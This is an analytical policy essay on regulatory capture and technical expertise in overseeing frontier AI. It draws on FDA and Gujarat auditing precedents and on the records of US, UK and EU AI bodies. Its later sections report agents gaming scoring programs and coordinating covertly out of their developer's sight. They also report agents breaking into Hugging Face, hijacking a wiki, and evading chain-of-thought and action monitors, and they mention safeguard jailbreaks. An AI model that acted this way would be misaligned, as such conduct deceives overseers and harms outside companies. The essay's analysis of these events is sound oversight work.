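It is more doubtful that the deadlines also made the decisions worse. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. They suspect that labels and plans for managing risks got too little attention in the final rush. Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations.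 When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

The FDA's own data show the same pattern as Carpenter's, but weakly. By its count, 5 of the 88 deadline drugs (5.7 per cent) left the market for safety reasons, compared with 6 of the other 226 (2.7 per cent). A gap that size could easily arise by chance. The deadlines may well have done some harm, but these figures can't establish how much.

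The FDA accepted review deadlines in exchange for industry fees, though a government could in principle pay for more reviewers without deadlines. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed the deadlines, but faced no comparable penalty for approving a dangerous drug.

### What the companies gained

Congress has to renew the law every five years, and before each renewal the FDA draws up new goals with companies, patients' groups and others. The 1997 goals required the agency to meet promptly with companies that were still developing a drug. It scheduled 1,361 such meetings in 2001. A typical one involved 17 reviewers, and a full meeting could take between 125 and 545 hours of staff time. Early advice may well produce better trials, but it also entitles companies to many hours of work from the people who will judge their drugs.

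POGO, a watchdog group, quotes Michael Carome of the campaign group Public Citizen, who thinks the fees have tilted the FDA towards industry. It also quotes David Kessler, who ran the FDA when the fees began and thinks the agency is stronger on balance but warns of "subtle biases". Some FDA staff told a National Academies inquiry that the source of their salaries made no difference to their work, while others worried about the time pressure and about what would happen if a displeased industry tried to end the fees.

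This does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because Congress approved the bargain openly and organised patients also wanted faster approvals. The clearest sign of industry's influence may be that, for the first ten years, the fees paid for reviewing applications but not for the additional work of monitoring drugs after approval. The FDA could not use the fees for that work until 2002, when it planned to spend about $71 million on it over five years. If the FDA had started sooner, there might be less argument now about whether faster reviews were safe.

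### Auditors in Gujarat

The Gujarat experiment changed auditors' incentives without trying to improve their skills. Since 1996 the state had required its dirtiest plants to pay a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

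The plants still chose their own auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. An audit report could cost as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them. The regulator regarded the reports as useless and gave them little more than a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For those plants:

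1. A lottery assigned the auditor, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Another technical agency repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits "back-checks".
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

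Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut such false reports by 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts. Better audits would probably have achieved less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

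Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows which mattered most. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but it didn't come from the experiment's random assignment. The threat of a back-check was probably important too. An auditor who falsified reports at ten plants, each with a one-in-five chance of a back-check, would have only about an 11 per cent chance of escaping every check.

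Pollution audits like Gujarat's are also easier to check than tests of frontier AI, because a second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and expect a similar number. Two teams that test an AI model for dangerous abilities may use different methods and honestly reach different conclusions, so an auditor's pay could not depend on agreement with a second team in quite the same way.

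### Who pays, who chooses and who re-checks

The fee law sped up drug reviews, and the Gujarat experiment reduced pollution. In both cases, as with the examiners lent to the Dallas savings and loan district in 1986, companies did not choose who judged them. Company money can evidently pay for useful work if a public body decides who does it, although companies may still attach conditions, as they did with the drug deadlines.

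The two programmes differ more sharply in re-checking. Gujarat's programme included re-checks, so the researchers could show that reports had become more accurate. The FDA's programme started without comparable funding for re-checks.

The main proposals for AI differ on all three points:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
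| Gujarat, new system | A central fund | A lottery | A separate technical agency |
| FDA drug review | Companies and taxpayers | The FDA | Little provision at first |
| Licensed private regulators | The AI company | The AI company, from a licensed list | The government |
| Evaluation clearing house | AI companies, through a common fee | The clearing house | A government body that oversees auditors |
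| Federal research centres | The government | The government | Federal agencies, before they decide |

### The New York and Illinois laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, who will pay for the office.

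The drug fees suggest that charging industry to fund its regulator need not be a problem. The office would be safer from influence if the state set the charge by a fixed formula and attached no promises about speed. The office would also need to be free to spend the money on investigating incidents, so it could compare developers' reports with what happened.

A similar law in Illinois is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. If developers hire and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. Requiring auditors to be qualified would not solve the problem, because Gujarat required that too.

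Illinois could borrow the back-checks without adopting the whole system, but checking one audit in five would not be enough. With only five developers, each audited once a year, there would be a 33 per cent chance that nobody checked any audit in a given year, so it would be better to repeat part of every one.

### The case for private regulators

Some writers think governments will never build enough technical capacity themselves. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that legislatures can't turn their aims into technical rules quickly enough, and that leaving the rules to industry gives companies decisions that belong to the public. They propose that the government set a target outcome, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition would reward regulators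 that found better or cheaper methods, which Hadfield and Clark doubt the public sector would develop. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers could submit to a private body that the government authorises and oversees, and prove that they met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the law would protect them from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball wants several such bodies to compete because nobody yet knows which approach works. He was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for a market in independent AI checks. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* adds that governments should build this market before a crisis forces them to rush.

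The case is persuasive where a government can't hire experts. A private firm can pay competitive salaries, and several firms might notice dangers that a single office would miss.

Critics reply that a company that chooses its regulator will choose a lenient one. Gujarat's auditors were licensed private firms, and competition between them drove the price of a report below the cost of doing the work. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from research comparing two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

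Hadfield and Clark's answer is that the government would audit the private regulators and could refuse them a licence. Gujarat's system was meant to work the same way, but although the regulator could strike off auditors, it had stopped relying on their reports. The proposal therefore still needs capable officials, though perhaps fewer of them. They could compare private regulators by counting outcomes such as fraudulent bank transactions or car accidents, but they can't count a catastrophe that has never happened. For the most serious AI dangers, they would have to judge the private regulators' methods, which takes much the same expertise as judging the developers.

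Ball's version would also reward false assurance, because a certificate from a lenient body would give a developer the same legal protection as one from a strict body unless the government noticed the difference. That protection would make it harder for people harmed by a misused model to sue the developer. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing by lowering their standards, but these depend on the same government oversight.

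### A clearing house and federal laboratories

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closer to the Gujarat model. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits and collect fees from developers. A developer could not pick a lenient auditor or stop paying a strict one. The government would also oversee the audit firms, but this would match Gujarat's back-checks only if someone repeated the tests rather than just inspecting the paperwork.

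Its weakness is that developers would join voluntarily. The company with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out, and those that joined could threaten to leave and take their fees with them. Gujarat's plants could not stay out or leave. A plan in Tech Policy Press would pay independent AI assessors from a pooled fund. Because money is not enough, it also calls for rules across the profession and a second reviewer for each assessment.

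Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work for the American government under long-term contracts and could assess AI models without any industry money. A presidential order of June 2026 told national security officials to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, and authorised the director of the National Security Agency both to set the standard and to decide which models met it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centres assess the models, leaving the final decision to the agencies. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income.

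Such centres may also find it easier to recruit. Another proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, argues that a new centre at the Commerce Department could compete with industry for staff, which ordinary government offices struggle to do.

Government-funded centres would be independent of companies but not of the government. A centre that depends on the Defense Department for contracts may hesitate to contradict it, and if the results are classified, few outsiders could tell that it had held back. Such a centre is better suited to catching technical errors than to resisting political pressure.

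### A test built by a vendor

In October 2026 the American testing centre CAISSI gained a chemistry test, DualChem, through a partnership with Scale AI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous.

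The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy says officials must interpret the results and make the decisions. The questions are secret, so developers can't train their models on them. These are sensible terms, and CAISSI obtained a specialised tool that might have taken it much longer to build alone.

It is less clear whether CAISSI became more skilled. Scale AI had earlier described a partnership in which the government created tests and independent organisations ran them. With DualChem, Scale led both tasks, although its researchers worked alongside the centre's. The company says it could easily repeat the exercise in other fields. If it does, CAISSI could acquire many more tests without having many people who know how to design them.

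Scale also sells testing services to private companies, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought a large stake in it in 2025. That doesn't mean the test is biased, and scoring a model on a fixed set of questions leaves less room for favouritism than asking an auditor's opinion. There is more room for it in choosing the questions than in scoring the answers, because a test can leave out the dangers a particular model handles worst. CAISSI could check for this by having its own chemists, or a university's, write another 50 questions and seeing whether the same models still scored worst.

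## How the American, British and European AI bodies have performed

CAISI has a budget of about $10 million a year and relied on Scale AI for its chemistry test. According to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026, its British counterpart, UK AISI, has roughly eight times as much money, but neither can order a developer to do anything. The EU AI Office has had that power since 2 August 2026, but it has few people to decide how to use it.

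| | CAISSI (United States) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | "Tiny", according to ABC News (November 2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | 36 in the unit that evaluates models (July 2026) |
| Budget | $10 million a year (November 2026) | About $80 million a year (November 2026) | About €9 million for outside help with testing (2025 tender) |
| Access | Voluntary agreements with developers (2026) | Voluntary agreements with developers (2026) | Legal power to request models and documents (since August 2026) |
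| Authority | None over developers (2026) | None over developers (2026) | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (since August 2026) |
| Independence | Informal reporting to a White House office (November 2026) | Part of a government department (2026) | Part of the European Commission (2026) |
| Publication | Mostly stopped (since June 2026) | Still publishes research (December 2026) | Confirmed a company's incident report but not its date (September 2026) |

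The European budget figure covers only a contract for outside specialists, so it understates what the Commission spends on the work. The table does not measure skill directly.

### The United States

CAISI found serious security flaws on a very small budget. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) describes how the centre's staff tested ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on someone's behalf. They found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of that computer and pose as the user on websites. OpenAI says it fixed both within one business day.

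The centre also tested Chinese models and published the results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised this work in a letter of 26 June 2026 to two White House officials. He wrote that the centre's findings about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek let American businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

The centre had three leaders between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days. Congressman Ro Khanna wrote in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). If they are right, the government removed a technical expert because of where he had worked. The evidence from SEC account reviewers would have supported keeping him away from Anthropic's models for a few years, but not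 removing him.

Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out too. The department expected to announce a new director within weeks. In November the centre still had only an acting director, who also runs its parent institute.

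Budd was writing about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Some publication continued. A joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared on the parent institute's website in July, and DualChem appeared through Scale AI in October. In August Khanna complained, among other things, that the centre no longer published what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told the centre in its AI Action Plan to research that subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

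Neither letter quotes an official reason for the halt, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. National security is a plausible reason. The president ordered a classified cyber test in June 2026, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether developers and researchers see the results. A detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out might help attackers, but that seems a weaker reason to withhold results about Chinese propaganda.

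Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the technology industry or for political reasons. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

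On this evidence, the halt does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because nobody has identified a company that asked for it. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may have done so out of self-interest, since a developer may prefer a friendly tester without legal powers to a regulator that can fine it. But political control is the more obvious cause of the centre's troubles, and hiring more engineers would not have protected the centre from it.

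In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November his administration had not said how it would check what they did. CAISI might be able to do some of the checking, but the public would learn the results only if the White House let it publish them.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI depends on developers to let it test their models and to act on what it finds, and some have done both. In its September 2025 account, OpenAI says the institute sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. OpenAI responded with software fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies, and further training of the filters that detect misuse.

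Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes a similar case, in which government testers found a general way around one of Anthropic's safeguards and the company redesigned the safeguard instead of just blocking that method.

These accounts come from the companies themselves, which choose what to report and gain credit for cooperating. But the companies also admit that outsiders found flaws their own staff had missed, which is mildly embarrassing, so the basic facts are probably right.

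The testers had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them details of how its safeguards worked and versions of the model with some protections switched off. An equally skilled team with only the public product would have needed longer to find the same weaknesses, and might have missed some. But a developer can withdraw voluntary access, so the institute has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies it tests. The New York Fed's examiners had a similar reason to stay on good terms with the banks, even though they had legal powers.

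The institute still publishes unwelcome findings about the industry as a whole. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Developers read this reasoning, called a chain of thought, to spot a model that is cheating or planning something dangerous. The institute also found that models had become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When it told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. It says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

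This is valuable work that few other governments could do. Its effect on safety is uncertain, because the institute can't require developers to build models whose reasoning people can follow. If doing so made a model slower or less capable, a company might agree with the report and still not change its models.

The Kimi K3 assessment shows that testers who have no working relationship with a developer may be unable to get the weaknesses they find fixed. UK AISI and CAISI found in July that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. Khanna's letter describes a researcher's report in August that the model had escaped from a third party's test environment and reached the open internet. The two governments had warned the public, but neither could make Moonshot, the developer, strengthen the safeguards. Anyone can also download the model, so a later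 improvement would not reach copies already in use.

### The European Union

Before August 2026 the European Commission also had to ask for access. OpenAI offered it a new model to examine. Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss the cyber risks of its Claude Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesman then said the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers took effect.

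Those powers let the Office demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before the powers began. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, who may be additional staff or largely the same people. Either way, the unit is small for its task. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff for one manufacturer, while *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reported that 24 developers had signed the European code of practice.

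The staff also have to make difficult judgements because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the code mostly does not prescribe particular tests or safeguards. Developers choose measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", and justify their choices. This flexibility is sensible when methods change every few months, but an official who can't tell a good justification from a bad one will have to defer to developers most of the time. The AI Act also generally lets companies assess their own compliance and sell a product without prior approval, so if the Office runs out of time, the product stays on sale.

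The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in dealings with the Office, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

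The requests show that the Office has started work, but not yet that any developer has changed a model as a result. Four months would be early to expect that.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent two of its staff to investigate along with a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives this outline:

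1. OpenAI set the agents hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake.
2. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.
3. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the program that scored the exercises.
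4. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

OpenAI's safeguards did not catch this in time. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the Centre for European Policy, draws on a talk OpenAI staff gave in August. OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' coordination, which came to light about two months later because of an unrelated outage. OpenAI removed the message board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Some agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was illegitimate. Those passages helped investigators afterwards, but nobody had a reliable way to pick them out of millions of records as they appeared.

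The AI Office learned of the break-in from OpenAI. According to a Commission official quoted by Reuters (Foo, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed the Commission privately before disclosing the incidents publicly. Anthropic's models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

It is doubtful whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in. Küsters points out that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and that its duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. Developers usually run the most dangerous tests before release, when they are finding out what a model can do, so this gap covers some of the times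 when a regulator would most want information.

DIGITAL SME, which represents small technology companies, makes a reasonable case for the other side. It notes that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, and argues that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Who is right may depend on which model's agents did what. Officials could settle that only by reading the agents' records, which OpenAI held. Even if OpenAI had a duty to report in July, the Office could not yet have fined it for failing to.

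A larger technical staff in Brussels would not have discovered the attack, because the Office could not see OpenAI's internal tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Skilled staff could have helped investigate afterwards. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed about a week of activity, using more than a thousand transcripts and roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. A unit of 36 people could attempt a similar investigation if it had the right to enter and access to the company's records. Küsters suggests aviation as a model, because its independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as passenger flights.

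The gap soon mattered again, when researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had pursued aims their developer did not intend. The Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

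The date matters because the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice gives them five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the wiki posts caused measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. A safety researcher would still want to know quickly that hundreds of agents could organise themselves unnoticed. Technical expertise might improve the rules here as well as their enforcement, because someone who understood agents could make certain behaviour reportable before it caused damage.

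### METR at Anthropic

METR has no legal powers and can investigate developers only with their permission, yet in November 2026 it produced a finding that none of the three government bodies had published, on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The size of the speed-up matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could develop new models faster than outsiders can test them.

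METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim about this danger. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

Anthropic published another risk report in August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how this differed from the private version, which METR also read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied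 a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was not false, but it understated how close the company was to an early-warning threshold in its safety policy. That threshold is a doubling of progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An equally skilled reader with only the public report could have suspected this but not checked it.

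METR then made its own estimate from Anthropic's internal data and interviews with the company's researchers between August and October. Most of the team concluded that, on tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up of about 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the increase by October.

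METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the danger worse, but a company protecting a commercial advantage would say the same. METR was free to state its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

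These terms were better than those of a lighter METR review of another part of the same risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto might make a reviewer write more cautiously even if it is never used.

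METR takes no payment from the companies for such work, but it needs them to invite it back. In their report on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues write that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Evaluators can also push back, as when OpenAI extended a planned two-day visit twice after Wijk and colleagues raised questions about the data.

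Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, argued the day after its publication that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold already. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic had just told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed so far. METR's report may have hastened that announcement, but Anthropic was already close to making it, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such information.

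A government could solve part of the publication problem by reading the redacted evidence and telling the public whether it supports METR's conclusions, without revealing the details. METR already works with UK AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office. The remaining obstacle is legal. UK AISI could see the evidence only if Anthropic agreed, and the AI Office might have to argue that the AI Act covers research with models Anthropic has not released.

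### Tests run and risks reduced

The numbers of tests, reports and information requests measure how active a body has been, not whether it has made AI safer. The repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 are better evidence, because testers identified specific faults and the companies say they fixed them. But the companies might have found some of the faults themselves a few weeks later, and a list of repairs doesn't show how many faults remain.

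Two teams that test the same safeguard separately could estimate how many faults both have missed, the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that British testers find 12 faults, American testers find 10, and 4 faults appear on both lists. The Americans have found a third of the British faults, so their 10 are probably about a third of all the faults, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams have found 18, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same easy faults. The method also requires the teams to work independently, but American and British testers have often worked together.

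Another measure of a safeguard's strength is how long an expert takes to defeat it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's testers took about 10 minutes to find a general way around the earlier model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one. This improves safety, at least against attackers with limited time or skill. The institute deserves only part of the credit, since developers were also working on their safeguards. Its testers still got past the protections of every system they examined.

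Comparing the three bodies can't isolate the effect of expertise, because they also differ in money, legal powers and political circumstances, and the European powers are only four months old. CAISI's history is more informative. In 2025 it helped OpenAI fix serious flaws with a small budget and no legal authority, so a modest amount of skill can be useful when a company cooperates. Its publications dwindled in 2026 after a reported political order, but its staff had also begun to leave, so it is hard to know how much it could have published without the order.

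The record also contains almost no evidence on whether expertise has changed who captures the rules. UK AISI advertises that its senior staff include people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their knowledge probably helped it find faults. They might also be gentler with old colleagues, as the SEC's account reviewers were. UK AISI could test this by asking outside specialists to rate the severity of a sample of faults without knowing which company's model each came from, then comparing their ratings with those of testers who used to work at that company.

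## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

CAISI has no authority over developers, but in June 2026 its parent department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials acted on a technical claim from another company, so the episode is a rare example of how a government with some expert testers uses them under pressure. Much of the account comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

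### From voluntary review to worldwide shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. Developers could ask whether a model's cyber abilities passed a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). If it did, they could give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The Commerce Department was only to be consulted, and the order disclaimed any power to require licences for new models.

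Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, before the review existed. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, to defend their own systems.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
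| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | Published order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable's safeguards | Anonymous sources |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Anonymous source at Anthropic |
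| 12 June, 5.21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline worldwide | Press reports |
| 26 June | A second letter lets certain organisations use Mythos | Letter quoted in the press |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Anthropic |

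The 12 June letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official as saying that Lutnick was acting at Trump's direction. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called to say that the letter would take the models offline, Lutnick reportedly replied that this was the goal.

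The legal basis was unusual. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that it often does so for chip sales to specific Chinese customers. Its letter to Anthropic, however, covered every foreigner in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that the department had advised three times since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter after the models had gone offline.

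### Where the technical claim came from

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the claim to a researcher at Amazon. Amazon told Anthropic first. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy then mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy reportedly added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called officials before the shutdown.

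It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) repeats an anonymous claim, first published by Politico, that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon says governments often seek its advice on security and it does not share the details.

The shutdown put Amazon's own money at risk but could also have brought it business. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire, and it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. It also sells other AI services, which some of Anthropic's customers might have bought instead. Nobody has shown that Amazon wanted the models withdrawn, so its warning does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. As in Callander and Li's model, officials had to guess at Amazon's motives unless they could check the warning themselves.

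The biggest gap in the record is whether they checked Amazon's finding. Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities and that his staff seem to have tested it days before the shutdown, but with little influence on the decision. Those tests may not have covered Amazon's finding. The official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention, which could mean before or after the letter.

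The NSA's role is even less clear. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that the Post's sources were anonymous and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman. None of these reports establishes whether the NSA examined Amazon's evidence before 12 June.

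### The security case and the reply

The administration had reasons to worry. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so a way past the safeguards mattered more than it would have for a weaker model. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the same level. TechSpot, drawing on The Economist, reported that Senator Mark Warner had disclosed that Mythos had cracked classified NSA systems. That account passed through several sources before reaching the public, and it concerns what Mythos could do, not whether Fable's safeguards worked.

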